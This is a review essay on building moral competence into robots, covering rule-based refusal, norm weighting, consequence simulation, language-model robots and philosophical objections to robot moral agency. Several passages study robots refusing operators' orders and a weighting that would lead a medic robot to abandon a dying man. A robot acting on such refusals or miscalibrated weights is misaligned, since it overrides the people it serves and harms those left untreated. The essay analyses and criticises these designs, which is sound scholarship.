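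*Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (Jackson and Williams, 2020) describes how DIARC, the Tufts cognitive architecture, processes an instruction in stages. A speech recogniser turns the sound into text, and a parser turns the text into a logical formula. The next component works out what the speaker intends, so that "Can you get the ball?" is treated as a request for the ball rather than a question about ability. Another identifies the objects the speaker is referring to. The goal manager then checks whether complying would involve any forbidden action or state. If not, the robot begins to act.

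Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, list five questions that a robot should answer before it accepts an order:

1. Do I know how to do it?
2. Am I physically able to do it?
3. Can I do it right now, given my other goals?
4. Does my social role oblige me to do it for this person?
5. Would it violate any norm?

Robots had long been able to refuse on the first few grounds. The last two are new, and one rule combines them:

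obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

When a speaker wants some result, the robot adopts it as a goal if it is obligated to bring that result about and has no permission to leave it undone. The obligation depends on who is speaking. A supervisor can give ordinary orders, but only an administrator can give certain reserved ones. The permission comes from a single principle, that any agent may refuse to do something that could harm someone, including the robot itself.

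In the demonstration, a person tells a Nao, a small humanoid robot, to sit down and then to stand up, and it does both. When the person tells it to walk forward, it says that it cannot, because there is no support ahead. The person repeats the order, and the robot says that walking is unsafe. The person then promises to catch it. The robot says "Okay" and walks at the next command.

The two refusals have different causes. When the robot received the first order, it had no reason to object, so it started its walking routine, which switched on the sonar, found no surface ahead and reported failure. The robot stored that fact. When the second order came, the stored fact and a rule that walking off an edge may cause harm permitted the robot not to walk, so it never adopted the goal. The promise worked as an exception to the rule about edges. None of the published rules checks whether the person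 can catch a robot or is honest.

Briggs and Scheutz called this a proof of concept, and they had hand-written the code that chooses an explanation for these cases. In the demonstration, the reason the robot gives for refusing is also the cause of its refusal, as moral communication requires. But its single principle is too simple for the robot medic. Traction hurts the Marine, so if pain counts as harm, the robot may refuse to apply it even when he would otherwise die. Unless somebody writes an exception in advance, these rules give the robot no way to compare the harm of acting with the harm of doing nothing.

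The order of the stages caused a different problem, because DIARC used to ask for clarification as soon as it found an ambiguous phrase, before any moral check. Jackson and Williams give the example of a person who tells a robot to punch "the student" when two students are present. The robot asks whether the person means Alice or Bob, and refuses only after the person answers "Alice". By asking, the robot implies that it would be willing to punch at least one of them, and after it refuses to punch Alice, it still seems willing to punch Bob.

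Their remedy is to copy the robot's model of the world for each possible meaning and simulate compliance in each copy. If no meaning is both feasible and permissible, the robot explains why. If exactly one is, the robot says it is assuming that meaning and starts work. If several are, it asks only about those. In their experiment with human participants, this appeared to remove the false impression. The fault had occurred even though every component worked as its designers intended, so moral competence depended on when in the sequence the check took place.

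A robot that objects to an offence must also choose how harshly to object. In *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality for Robotic Norm Violation*, Wen and Williams (2022) score a possible reply by adding its moral benefit and its social cost. The moral benefit is greater when the reply does more to correct listeners who misjudge how serious the offence was. The social cost is the offender's embarrassment, weighted by how much the offender cares about each listener's opinion. Wen and Williams call the model naive and devote most of the paper to its faults. For instance, it treats the victim like any other listener, and it counts all embarrassment as bad although some of it may teach the offender something.

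### From a quick flag to a formal proof

Tufts University's project page, *Moral Competence in Computational Architectures for Robots*, describes several levels in Bringsjord's plan for a fast ethical check backed by slower reasoning. The fastest level only flags ethically charged situations. It is inspired by UIMA, a software framework behind Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The next level combines deduction with analogy. The levels above it use increasingly expressive logics, which can represent, for example, what an agent believes or ought to do. People could add information in English, and the robot would present its proofs and arguments in English too.

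If the robot medic saw a wounded man, its fast level would flag the situation. The robot might then find a similar case by analogy, and if time allowed, its upper levels would try to prove which action its duties permit. A person can inspect each step of a proof, but the conclusion may be wrong if a premise is false. The whole system also depends on the fast level, because the slower levels examine only the situations it flags.

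A proposal from Tufts shows how analogy could work. In *Enabling Basic Normative HRI in a Cognitive Robotic Architecture*, Sarathy, Wilson and colleagues (2016) imagine a person asking a kitchen robot for something to cut a tomato with. The robot has a rule, with a certainty of at least 0.8, that sharp-edged objects in a kitchen are for cutting. It is fully certain that it is in a kitchen and 0.95 certain that the knife it sees has a sharp edge, so it concludes with a certainty of at least 0.76 (0.8 × 0.95) that the knife is suitable.

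Before the robot walks up behind the person with the knife, it compares its plan with scenes in its memory. The closest match, with a similarity score of 0.4465, is a scene in which somebody creeps up on a victim with a baseball bat. A scene in which somebody surprises a friend with flowers scores 0.4285, and one in which a cook carrying a hot saucepan warns the people nearby scores 0.2910. Because the closest match is morally bad, the robot adds a warning to its plan. The saucepan scene is now the closest match, and the robot goes ahead.

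The procedure finds a sensible solution without a specific rule about knives and backs. But the result depends only on whether the closest scene is acceptable, and the scene with the bat was just 0.018 closer than the one with the flowers. If the scene with the flowers had been closer, the robot would have judged it acceptable to approach silently with a knife.

### Norms with weights

None of this settles what a robot should do when every available action breaks some norm, as it does for Rob with the painkiller. In standard deontic logic, a conflict between two duties implies that everything is obligatory. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, avoid this with a program that calculates how the robot can best satisfy its norms as a set, instead of drawing conclusions from the conflicting duties.

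In one approach, each norm is a formula in linear temporal logic, which adds a few operators for time to ordinary logic. G φ means that φ holds at every step from now on, F φ means that it holds at some step, X φ means that it holds at the next step, and φ U ψ means that φ holds until ψ does. "Keep all rooms clean" becomes G roomsClean. A norm against interrupting somebody uses U, because the robot must stay silent until the person has stopped talking. Each norm also has a positive weight w that represents its importance.

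The world is a Markov decision process. This is a list of possible states, a list of the actions available in each, and for each action the probability that it leads to each next state. At every step the robot chooses an ordinary action and also decides, for each norm, whether to keep or suspend it. If it suspends a norm, the program treats that step as if it had not happened as far as this norm is concerned, and charges the norm's weight. The violation cost of a whole course of events τ is

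Viol(τ) = W₀ + γW₁ + γ²W₂ + … = Σₜ γᵗWₜ

where t counts the time steps, Wₜ is the total weight of the norms that the robot suspends at step t, and γ is a discount factor, at least 0 and below 1, that makes later violations count for less. A policy is a rule that tells the robot what to do after any history of events. The program looks for the policy with the lowest expected violation cost, which means the average over all the courses of events that might follow, weighted by their probabilities. The robot thus suspends the least important norms for the shortest time.

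Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the method on a simulated vacuum cleaner that shares two rooms with a person. They gave a weight of 1 to keeping the rooms clean, 5 to not interrupting the person, 200 to avoiding damage to the vacuum cleaner, and 40,000 to keeping the person from injury. They used a discount factor of 0.99.

- With a puddle that would damage it, the robot waits three steps for the water to evaporate. This costs 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.9701, against 200 for vacuuming at once.
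- With broken glass that it cannot warn the person about, it vacuums the glass and damages itself, at a cost of 200. The person has a 0.125 chance of walking in at each step, so leaving the glass for even one step would cost at least 1 + 0.125 × 40,000 = 5,001.
- If it can warn the person, who is probably on the phone, it interrupts the call and then leaves the glass on the floor for ever. The interruption costs about 4 and the permanent mess 100, which together is still less than 200.

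Most people would accept the first two choices. The third depends on the discount factor, which is there for the technical reason that a never-ending violation would otherwise have an infinite penalty. At a discount factor of 0.99, a mess that lasts forever has a total penalty of 100. At 0.999 the penalty would be 1,000, and the robot would damage itself to clean up the glass. Kasenberg and Scheutz admit that it is debatable whether future wrongs should count for less.

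### The wounded Marine in numbers

The same method can be applied to the robot medic, here with invented numbers. Suppose one time step is five minutes and the medic has three norms. It must not keep the field hospital waiting past the deadline (weight 10 for each step of delay). It must not cause pain (weight 5). It must not let a soldier die whom it could have saved (weight 200, applied once). Treating the leg takes four steps, one of them painful, and makes the delivery four steps late. If the robot drives on, the medication arrives on time, but the Marine has a 0.25 chance of dying before anyone else reaches him. The calculation omits the discount because it hardly matters over so few steps.

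| Assumptions (all invented) | Cost of stopping | Cost of driving on | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 4 × 10 + 5 = 45 | 0.25 × 200 = 50 | Stop |
| Weight of delay 12 instead of 10 | 4 × 12 + 5 = 53 | 0.25 × 200 = 50 | Drive on |
| Chance of death 0.20 instead of 0.25 | 4 × 10 + 5 = 45 | 0.20 × 200 = 40 | Drive on |
| Weight of pain 11 instead of 5 | 4 × 10 + 11 = 51 | 0.25 × 200 = 50 | Drive on |

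The robot's choice changes when the weight given to delay exceeds 11.25. That weight has to represent everything about the hospital's patients that the published case leaves out. If ten patients were dying at the hospital, the robot would need a far higher weight or, better, a separate norm about their deaths with its own probability.

The last row shows a more troubling reversal. The robot abandons a man who may bleed to death, and the deciding factor is the pain that saving him would cause. No medic would accept that as a reason. It happens because the robot adds all violations into one sum, so a minor norm can decide a close case even if it should be irrelevant there. The norms could instead be ranked strictly, so that pain never counts against a life, and Kasenberg and Scheutz mention such orderings as future work. But then the tiniest risk to a life would outweigh any amount of pain.

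The calculation lets two officers who disagree about the Marine find out whether they differ over how important the delivery is or over his chances. The robot can also report which norm it suspended and for how long.

### A robot that simulates consequences

Winfield began with consequences instead of norms. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot*, he explains that a robot can estimate consequences by simulation, whereas it is much harder to see how to build a robot that follows duties or has virtues. His robots carry a "consequence engine", a simulator that models the robot, its surroundings and nearby agents. According to Robohub's *Ethical robots*, the robot generates possible next actions, tests each in the simulator and blocks the unsafe ones. Its ordinary controller then picks from the rest. An ethical version also predicts what will happen to others and favours actions that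 reduce harm to them. The engine described in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) likewise rules out actions, as does the ethical governor that Arkin designed for armed robots.

The first trials used small wheeled robots called e-pucks. One, the A-robot, had the consequence engine, and others, the H-robots, stood in for people. *Towards an ethical robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) reports that the A-robot would sometimes compromise its own safety to keep an H-robot from harm. In *On internal models, part 2* (2014), Winfield remarked that the team had set out to test a consequence engine and ended up with a robot that seemed to follow Asimov's first and third laws, which tell a robot to protect people and then itself. He called it "minimally ethical" but did not claim that an ethicist would accept it as ethical.

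The team then sent two H-robots towards the hole at once. The electronics magazine Elektor reports that the A-robot sometimes saved one or the other, and occasionally both. In several runs it went back and forth between them until both had fallen in.

The robot seems to waver because its engine keeps reassessing the situation and nothing commits it to the rescue it has begun. When the H-robots move, the better choice may change, and the robot turns round. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* describes a similar risk in a later version of the engine, which runs every few seconds. If the world changes while the robot is carrying out a new goal, the engine may create an even newer one that takes priority. A planner like Kasenberg and Scheutz's is less prone to this because it compares whole courses of action, including the one in which the robot wavers and saves nobody. But that planner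 needs the probabilities of everything that may happen, while Winfield's robot needs only a rough simulation of the next moments.

*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) compares the earlier version, which ran on e-puck robots, with the later one, which ran on Nao robots. The e-pucks divided their small arena into a grid and evaluated every possible action, whereas the Naos tested only a sample. Both versions relied on simplifying assumptions about how people and other robots move and where they are heading. Those assumptions are reasonable for a wheeled robot rolling towards a hole, but less so for a frightened person, who may turn back.

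Dennis, Fisher and Winfield later verified the first engine, which means checking mathematically that the program always behaves as specified. They replaced its numerical scores with logical comparisons of how severe each outcome was and whether a human or a robot suffered it. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) describes a simple program built for this purpose, with the engine in a simulated environment. Such a check can establish that a robot follows its ranking of harms, but not that the ranking is right or that real people move the way simulated ones do.

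Winfield's work has the clear advantage of having run on physical robots. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only one other project that had equipped robots with moral principles, by Anderson and Anderson; the rest of the field was theory and simulation. Simulating consequences can also work with ethics other than Winfield's. Jackson and Williams use it inside DIARC to find out whether an order would lead to something forbidden. The two approaches differ mainly in what they check the result for. Winfield's robot checks for harm, so it has no reason to avoid interrupting a phone call or breaking a promise unless someone gets hurt. A robot with explicit norms can object to both and name the norm when it explains itself.

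### Who sets the weights

In the vacuum-cleaner study, the designers chose the weights, and the method gives no reason why a person's injury should count 200 times as much as damage to the robot, rather than 20 or 20,000 times. The 0-to-1 scale that Malle and colleagues propose does not directly solve this, because people's answers on it show which of two norms is stronger but not how many violations of one would equal one violation of the other.

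In a later paper by Kasenberg and Scheutz, *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, the robot learns the weights from demonstrations. The program searches for weights under which the best policy would resemble the behaviour it has observed. The weights then come from other people's practice instead of the designer's opinion, which is an improvement when the demonstrators are good nurses or medics. The method works poorly for rare conflicts, since few people demonstrate how they choose between making a delivery and helping a bleeding Marine. The robot will also learn the weights of people who behave badly.

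Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'*, note that norms and their relative weights also vary between cultures, so the same order may deserve a refusal in one place but not in another. Wen and Williams suggest asking people in each community which norms they follow in which situations. This would give the weights some legitimacy, but it doesn't settle what to do when members of one community disagree. Anyone who can set the weights can also deliberately set them badly, which is one reason for the claim that ethical robots are easy to turn into unethical ones.

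### Unstated norms, faulty perception and computing cost

A robot cannot weigh a norm that nobody has given it. Briggs and colleagues imagine a builder who asks a robot for one more floor plank, and the robot rips a board off the neighbour's fence. The order was harmless, but no one had thought to mention the fence. Kasenberg and Scheutz's paper also leaves out some familiar kinds of norm, namely explicit permissions and the duties that arise only after a person has broken another duty, such as the duty to apologise.

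A robot can make errors of perception before it starts any moral reasoning. In the Marine case, misjudging the risk of death by five percentage points has the same effect as changing a weight. Recognising a context is harder than estimating one quantity, because it depends on who is doing what to whom, in which role and in which room. In 2019 Malle and colleagues considered this out of reach for the machines of the time. The weighted method also assumes that the robot knows the true probability of every result of every action, though Kasenberg and Scheutz concede that it rarely does.

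The amount of computation rises steeply with the number of norms. At each step the robot may keep or suspend each norm, so every ordinary action comes in 2ⁿ versions for n norms. The vacuum cleaner's four norms give 16 versions, and 20 norms, far fewer than a hospital has, give more than a million. The number of states that the program has to examine also grows exponentially.

The obvious remedy is to load only the norms that matter in the current context. Nearly every norm that people named in Malle's early research belonged to only one scene, so this could shorten the list considerably. But the robot must then recognize its context correctly. If it mistakes a sickroom for a storeroom, it will use the wrong norms even if its reasoning is sound.

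### Robots run by language models

Large language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text, have changed which of these problems are hardest. In a robot that runs on one, the model takes in the instruction, often together with camera images, and proposes a plan. Engineers no longer need to write a grammar for every way of asking for a ball. The training text also contains a great many norms that no one had to list, and a current model asked for a plank can usually work out that it shouldn't take one from the neighbour's fence. Models that process both images and text can describe many of the relations in a scene, so the pessimism of 2019 about perception is out of date. A robot that acts on such descriptions will still make mistakes, however.

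These robots lack explicit norms, each stored with its context and strength. When the Nao stopped at the edge, a stored norm caused the refusal. The model can produce a fluent reason for refusing an order, but there may be no such norm behind the refusal. Nobody can look up how much weight the model gives to the Marine's life, or change that weight without changing anything else. Safety benchmarks are useful for measuring how these robots behave, but a robot can score well without storing such weights explicitly.

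Briggs and colleagues argued in 2021 against leaving a robot's refusals to end-to-end neural dialogue systems, because these could not account for what a particular wording implies. Language models have since become much better at tact, so that part of the argument has weakened. The demand that people be able to inspect the robot's reasons does not depend on how well it talks.

One approach is to have the robot take in norms through language but represent them explicitly. Olson's Northwestern University thesis, *A Formal Theory of Norms*, develops a calculus that derives from people's statements which norms they believe in, and that detects and resolves conflicts among those statements. The calculus is defeasible, meaning it can withdraw a conclusion when new information arrives. In a robot, a language model could turn speech and images into formal statements, and a planner that works with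 explicit norms could make the decision. People could then inspect the planner's reasons. But if the model mistranslated its input, the planner would have the wrong norm, and someone would still have to decide how much weight each norm gets.

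## The objection that robots cannot be moral agents

Somebody has to choose a robot's norms and decide how much weight to give each one. Noel Sharkey, the robotics researcher who accepted the wounded Marine as a good example, thinks the robot will never have any morality beyond what those people give it. He told Tucker that the Navy's project would not produce a moral robot, because a moral robot would have to be a moral agent, able to understand others and know what it means to suffer. Engineers may install some rules of ethics, he said, but the robot "won't really care" and will follow its designer's idea of ethics.

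Other critics also conclude that robots cannot be moral agents, but they argue from premises about living bodies, reasons for acting, or what it is to be a particular person. A reply that refutes one of these arguments often does not refute the others.

### Knowing what it is to suffer

One of the two arguments in Sharkey's remark is that the robot is not a moral agent because its ethics comes from somebody else. As it stands, this argument rules out too much, since children also start with other people's ethics. A defender could compare design with manipulation. If someone had secretly shaped all of a man's motives, most people would hesitate to blame him for what he did, and designers shape robots more thoroughly than that. But the comparison is weaker when designers determine less of the robot's ethics. A robot that had learned most of its norms from nurses and patients would not be following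 any one designer's idea of ethics.

Sharkey's other argument, about suffering, is stronger, and Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, has developed a fuller version of it. A zombie, in the philosophy of mind, is an imaginary being physically identical to a conscious person but without any experience. It screams and pulls its hand off the stove, but it feels no pain. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that algorithms are a functional kind of moral zombie. Her reasoning runs roughly as follows:

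1. A being that has never felt pain does not understand what it means to inflict pain.
2. A being that feels nothing cannot value anything.
3. A being that values nothing cannot act for moral reasons, so it is not a moral agent.
4. Algorithms feel nothing.

Véliz therefore concludes that algorithms are not moral agents. In Véliz's view, an algorithm can have at most a list of so-called values, perhaps with numbers for their importance. This fairly describes the weighted norms in Kasenberg and Scheutz's simulated vacuum cleaner.

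The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which the philosopher Jen Semler rejects. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025), she imagines philosophers helping engineers who must build a robot that is a moral agent without making it conscious. She defines a moral agent as an entity that can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. Such an entity must act intentionally, have moral concepts, respond to moral reasons, and understand why acts are right or wrong. She argues that each of these capacities is possible without consciousness.

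Intentional action needs beliefs and desires, and many of these do not feel like anything. Someone who believes that Switzerland is a country has no sensation of believing it. A teacher may want a marker for the whiteboard without any feeling of wanting it. Pain is a harder case for Semler's argument, because part of the concept is how pain feels, and a robot would lack that part. The robot could still know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do. She thinks this is enough for the robot to know its obligations.

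She adopts the philosopher Alison Hills's list of the abilities involved in moral understanding. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow another person's explanation, give one in their own words, and draw the right conclusion in a similar new case. None of these abilities obviously requires feeling. People also recognise that it is wrong to hurt an octopus, though they have no idea what an octopus's pain is like.

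The octopus example does not fully refute Véliz's first premise, because the people who worry about octopuses have felt pain themselves. Véliz requires an agent to have some sense of what pleasure and pain are, not to have felt every kind of pain. Semler admits that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, so her claim is partly speculative. She asks her opponents to explain what a small amount of experience adds that knowledge about pain cannot.

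The objectors' best answer is probably that nothing matters to a being that feels nothing. Semler replies that people sometimes do what is right however it makes them feel, so moral motivation cannot consist in seeking good feelings. She is right, but a person who does her duty without pleasure may still care about it in a way that involves experience. The disagreement is over whether a desire that merely drives behaviour is enough for valuing something. Semler accepts that her argument will not persuade those who tie responsibility itself to emotion.

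Even if she is right, her argument does little to show that existing robots are moral agents. She expects artificial moral agents to take a long time to develop and says that simple chatbots do not qualify. A robot medic that represents pain as a single number would fail Hills's tests, since it could not explain why traction is worth the pain or recognise the same reason in a different injury.

### Living bodies and human responsibility

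Amanda Sharkey, of the University of Sheffield, takes up the more practical question of why people, and not robots, should be held responsible for what robots do in *Can robots be responsible moral agents?* (2017). She argues that moral agency depends on biological and social capacities that robots lack. On her account, people care about others because they are living creatures who can be harmed and who grow up depending on one another. Robots have no such bodies or bonds, so she concludes that they are not moral agents and that humans must remain responsible.

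Her argument works only if biology is the only possible basis for moral agency. Human beings plausibly came to care about others through their bodies and families, but this does not show that nothing else could produce the same capacity. Semler's robot would respond to moral reasons without a biological basis. Someone who thinks that real caring needs a living body will say that the robot only imitates the capacity, and observing its behaviour could not easily prove them wrong.

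Amanda Sharkey also has an argument that does not depend on biology. *Artificial Moral Agents*, a 2025 review by Reiter, Norman and colleagues, reports her point that people always take part in making or training a machine, however autonomously it later decides. Its output is therefore never wholly independent of them, and they cannot hand their responsibility over to it. This is a good reason to think that people keep some responsibility, but it does not establish that the robot has none, because two parties can share responsibility, as a company and its employees do. For courts and hospitals, people's continuing responsibility may be what matters, and it would remain even if a robot became a moral agent. Whether people can always fairly bear that responsibility is the problem of the responsibility gap, which critics have raised most forcefully about weapons.

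In *Can we program or train robots to be good?*, Sharkey (2020) discusses robots that researchers had built and described as "ethical" or "minimally ethical". These robots worked only in narrow settings, and she thinks researchers use such words without enough justification. For example, an engineer could describe the rescues by Winfield's "minimally ethical" robot as collision avoidance extended to a second machine.

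She concludes that it is more responsible to keep robots out of situations that demand moral competence than to continue trying to make them ethical. For the robots of the time, she can support this simply by observing that they handle such situations badly, without a theory of agency. If robots came to handle them well, she would have to argue that they still do not care, or that people need to be kept responsible.

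### Whether moral judgement can be written down

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, three American philosophers, wanted an objection to autonomous weapons that better engineering could not remove. They published two in 2015. Their first concerns any machine that has to make moral judgements, armed or not. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) lays it out in three lines:

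1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable, meaning that someone could reduce it to a complete list of principles.
2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. Therefore a machine cannot exercise moral judgement.

Purves and his colleagues spend most of their effort on the second premise. They cite John McDowell, who argued in 1979 that however carefully someone draws up a moral code, cases will turn up in which applying it mechanically seems wrong. Jonathan Dancy goes further and argues that people don't judge by general principles at all, but respond to the details of each case. Many philosophers who do believe in principles think that applying them requires judgement.

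The robot medic is a case of the kind McDowell had in mind, since both weighted sums and a strict ranking of its norms led to unacceptable results. A third method could fix the problem with the strict ranking, but it would presumably fail in some other case. One example does not prove that every code must fail, but it makes that premise easier to believe.

The first premise is weaker. Engineers can have a machine infer moral principles from a large number of sample cases, as Philosophical Disquisitions pointed out in 2015. The programmer then writes the rules for learning but not the moral principles. A large language model, for example, picks up norms from its training text. It still runs on step-by-step instructions, but they specify arithmetic rather than moral rules.

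To keep their conclusion, Purves and his colleagues would have to claim that no computation of any kind can reproduce moral judgement. They do cite the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that a computer's discrete instructions could never capture the tacit knowledge in human decisions. His claim concerns the limits of computers in general, and progress in machine learning gives some reason to doubt it.

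Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, defends a version of this objection that applies to machines that infer their moral principles from examples. He relies on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no single program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. Passamonti turns moral problems into what he calls "algorithmic moral questions" and argues that the halting problem makes moral reasoning intractable for these machines.

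The theorem, however, rules out only a general method for deciding whether any given program will halt. A robot medic needs a good enough answer to one case before the Marine bleeds to death, and its designers can make it stop deliberating at a deadline. People have no general solution to the halting problem either. The theorem therefore distinguishes people from machines only if human moral reasoning is not a computation, which Turing's proof does not establish.

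### Acting for the right reasons

The second objection from Purves and his colleagues would apply even to a machine whose decisions were as good as a person's. They hold that acting rightly in matters of life and death requires acting for the right reasons. Acting for a reason requires certain attitudes, such as beliefs and desires, or taking some fact to count in favour of the act. They argue that machines have no such attitudes, so machines can do what morality requires but not for the right reasons.

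They support the demand for right reasons with two examples from war: a racist soldier who obeys every rule but kills out of hatred, and a sociopath who attacks only legitimate targets but, like an autonomous weapon, is unmoved by moral considerations. Most people would be uneasy about sending either to fight, and more uneasy about a policy of recruiting large numbers of such soldiers.

It is a separate question how much weight this unease deserves. In a hypothetical case from Philosophical Disquisitions, a human soldier with sound moral judgement selects a morally wrong target 20 per cent of the time because he is slow and misreads the field. A machine without moral reasons does so 5 per cent of the time. Choosing the soldier over the machine would mean 15 more wrong targets in every hundred. Purves and his colleagues regard their objection as a strong reason against such machines, but not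 an absolute ban, and accept that a large enough advantage could outweigh it.

*Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) makes a different reply. It argues that real soldiers are likely but not certain to act for the right reason, so a weapon that cannot act for a wrong reason is morally preferable to them. Only ideal soldiers would be better than the weapon in this respect. This reply addresses whether to deploy such weapons. It does not support the claim that robots can be moral agents, because it accepts that the weapon acts for no reason at all.

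Whether robots can act for moral reasons depends on what a reason is. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, published in Philosophy Now, James Moor describes "explicit ethical agents", machines that identify and process ethical information and work out reasonable resolutions when principles conflict. He thinks they can be regarded as acting from ethics, not merely according to it. Semler gives the example of an agent without consciousness that believes helping a stranger is right, wants to do what is right, and so helps. She thinks acting on a moral reason requires nothing more.

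Whether Briggs and Scheutz's Nao robot acted for a reason depends on what counts as a reason. A stored fact and a stored rule caused its refusal to walk off an edge, and it accurately reported why it refused. It had one principle about harm but no idea why harm matters. The Nao had a simple reason if a reason is whatever plays the part of a belief or desire in producing an act, but it had none if the agent must also see why the consideration counts.

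### Standing behind a judgement

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, thinks the debate has focused too much on how machines work and too little on what ethics is. His paper *Why machines cannot be moral* (2021) builds on the work of the Australian moral philosopher Raimond Gaita and begins with an example about a phone app.

Adam's father, Zack, is in a coma after a car accident and has left no instructions. If Adam tells the doctors to stop treatment, Zack will probably die and his organs could save three people. If the doctors do everything they can, Zack will probably live another ten years in worse health. Zack has spent his career defending utilitarianism, the view that people should do what is best for the greatest number, but he often put his own family first. Adam loves him and does not know what to do. A friend recommends an app that very accurately reproduces the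 advice a panel of ethics experts would give. Adam follows the app's advice and sleeps well.

Sparrow contrasts Adam with Brian, who uses an app to work out the interest on a mortgage, and Charles, who lets a good mechanic decide how to repair his car. Nobody would call Brian or Charles shallow. If the advice turns out to be wrong, they can tell themselves that they relied on the best information they had. Adam cannot console himself in this way, because any remorse he feels will be about his own decision. Unlike Brian's sum, Adam's dilemma is not something another person could resolve for him.

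Sparrow uses this contrast to make two arguments about machines. The first is that a machine cannot make a moral decision of its own. A moral decision has to be a decision for the one who makes it, and that requires a being for whom remorse makes sense. Sparrow argues that a machine is not such a being, because it makes no sense to suppose that guilt has blighted its life or that forgiveness has transformed it.

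His other argument is that the force of ethical advice depends partly on the adviser's life and character, and on whether the adviser stands behind the words. A sentence that is profound when spoken by a person of great moral seriousness can be banal when printed on a tea towel. Machines have no lives that could show they understand what is at stake, and they lack faces or bodies expressive enough for anyone to tell whether they are sincere or glib. Sparrow concludes that machines can be neither wise nor foolish, and that they give ethical advice only in the way a book does.

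Neither argument depends on whether ethics can be codified, so both apply as much to a machine that learns its ethics from examples as to one with written rules. The first argument depends most on the requirement that a moral agent be able to feel remorse. Psychopaths pose a difficulty for it because they may feel no remorse, yet Semler suggests they may simply be bad moral agents. Sparrow could answer that a psychopath is a human being who lacks remorse, whereas a machine is not the kind of thing that could feel it. That answer preserves the argument but makes it depend heavily on what kind of being the agent is.

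The example about Adam also supports less than it may appear to. He would have been just as shallow if he had obeyed a panel of human ethicists without thinking, so his fault lies in handing over the decision, whether to people or to a machine. The example fits Sparrow's claim that people cannot pass on their moral decisions, but it reveals little about how well Rob, the care robot, might decide whether to give the painkiller. Sparrow grants that a machine's choices may have better or worse consequences and convey more or less respect for people. In Rob's case, he would say that the designers or users made the moral decision when they put the robot there and must answer for the result. When the stakes are high enough, he regards that as a strong reason not to use the machine.

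### Replies that set the mind aside

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), proposed a definition of moral agency that does not require mental states. They judge a system at a chosen level of abstraction, meaning by a particular set of observable features. At that level, the system is an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its own state without outside prompting, and can change the rules by which it does so. An agent is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or harm. Reiter and colleagues use the same three criteria, which they call interactivity, autonomy and adaptability, and add that an observer judges the agent's behaviour against a threshold.

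Floridi and Sanders separate accountability from responsibility. On their account, a program can be the source of a wrong, and people can correct, disconnect or delete it without supposing that it meant harm or deserves punishment. This is useful advice for anyone in charge of a harmful machine, but it doesn't answer the critics, who were asking about responsibility, understanding or reasons. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a home and may trip someone would probably meet their criteria for moral agency. Semler, who also denies that moral agents need consciousness, calls such accounts highly revisionary and argues from the stricter, more usual criteria.

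Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology, conceded more to the critics in *Moral appearances* (2010). He accepted that robots lack consciousness and feelings, and that a robot that merely followed rules would be dangerous in the way a psychopath is. But he argued that people rely on how others appear when treating them as moral, without inspecting their minds. A robot that learned to appear emotional and moral could therefore become "quasi-moral" and take some part in human moral life.

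Sparrow makes nearly the same observation, that people see grief or remorse in a face and do not normally infer it from evidence, but he draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks nothing a machine outputs can remove the doubt about whether anything inside it corresponds to that output, and that this doubt eventually destroys the distinction between real and false remorse in a machine. He suspects that if machines ever became expressive enough to overcome this doubt, it would be unclear whether they were still machines.

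Language models have made a machine's apparent capacities a poorer guide to its real ones than they were in 2010. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, coin the term "linguistic pareidolia" for the impression that a mind lies behind coherent and emotionally expressive text, much as people see faces in clouds. Better conversation may strengthen this impression without adding evidence that the machine has the capacities people attribute to it. For example, many more machines can now sustain a convincing apology through a long exchange, whether or not anything in them resembles regret. Freire and colleagues do not claim that it is always a mistake to attribute mental states to machines. They prefer to call a system that pursues goals with some autonomy an "agentic tool", which grants it the ability to act without implying human-like intentions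 or moral responsibility.

Bryson (2018), in *Patiency is not a virtue*, doubts that there is a fact to discover about whether robots are moral agents. Societies keep changing both their machines and their ethical systems, so whether to grant robots moral agency is a question about what people ought to do. On this view, a society might refuse robots that status to keep their owners and makers responsible. Amanda Sharkey's practical conclusion could then be defended without her premise about biology. But granting robots moral agency would not make them feel anything, so Véliz's question about what they understand would remain.

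### Whether competence is a sufficient answer

The Navy programme's answer is that it set out to build moral competence, not full moral agents. In *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, Scheutz starts from the practical fact that autonomous robots will have to make decisions on their own, from health care to the battlefield, and that some of those decisions will be inadequate. This premise does not require a robot to feel or to deserve blame.

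This is a reasonable answer to both Sharkeys and to much of what Véliz argues. A hospital can accept that its robot has never suffered, hold its own staff responsible, and still want the robot to recognise pain and treat it as important. It is a weaker answer to Purves and Sparrow, because they deny that a machine can make moral judgements at all, and Malle and Scheutz themselves list judgement as an element of moral competence. If Purves and Sparrow are right, the robot lacks part of that competence, whether or not anyone calls it a moral agent.

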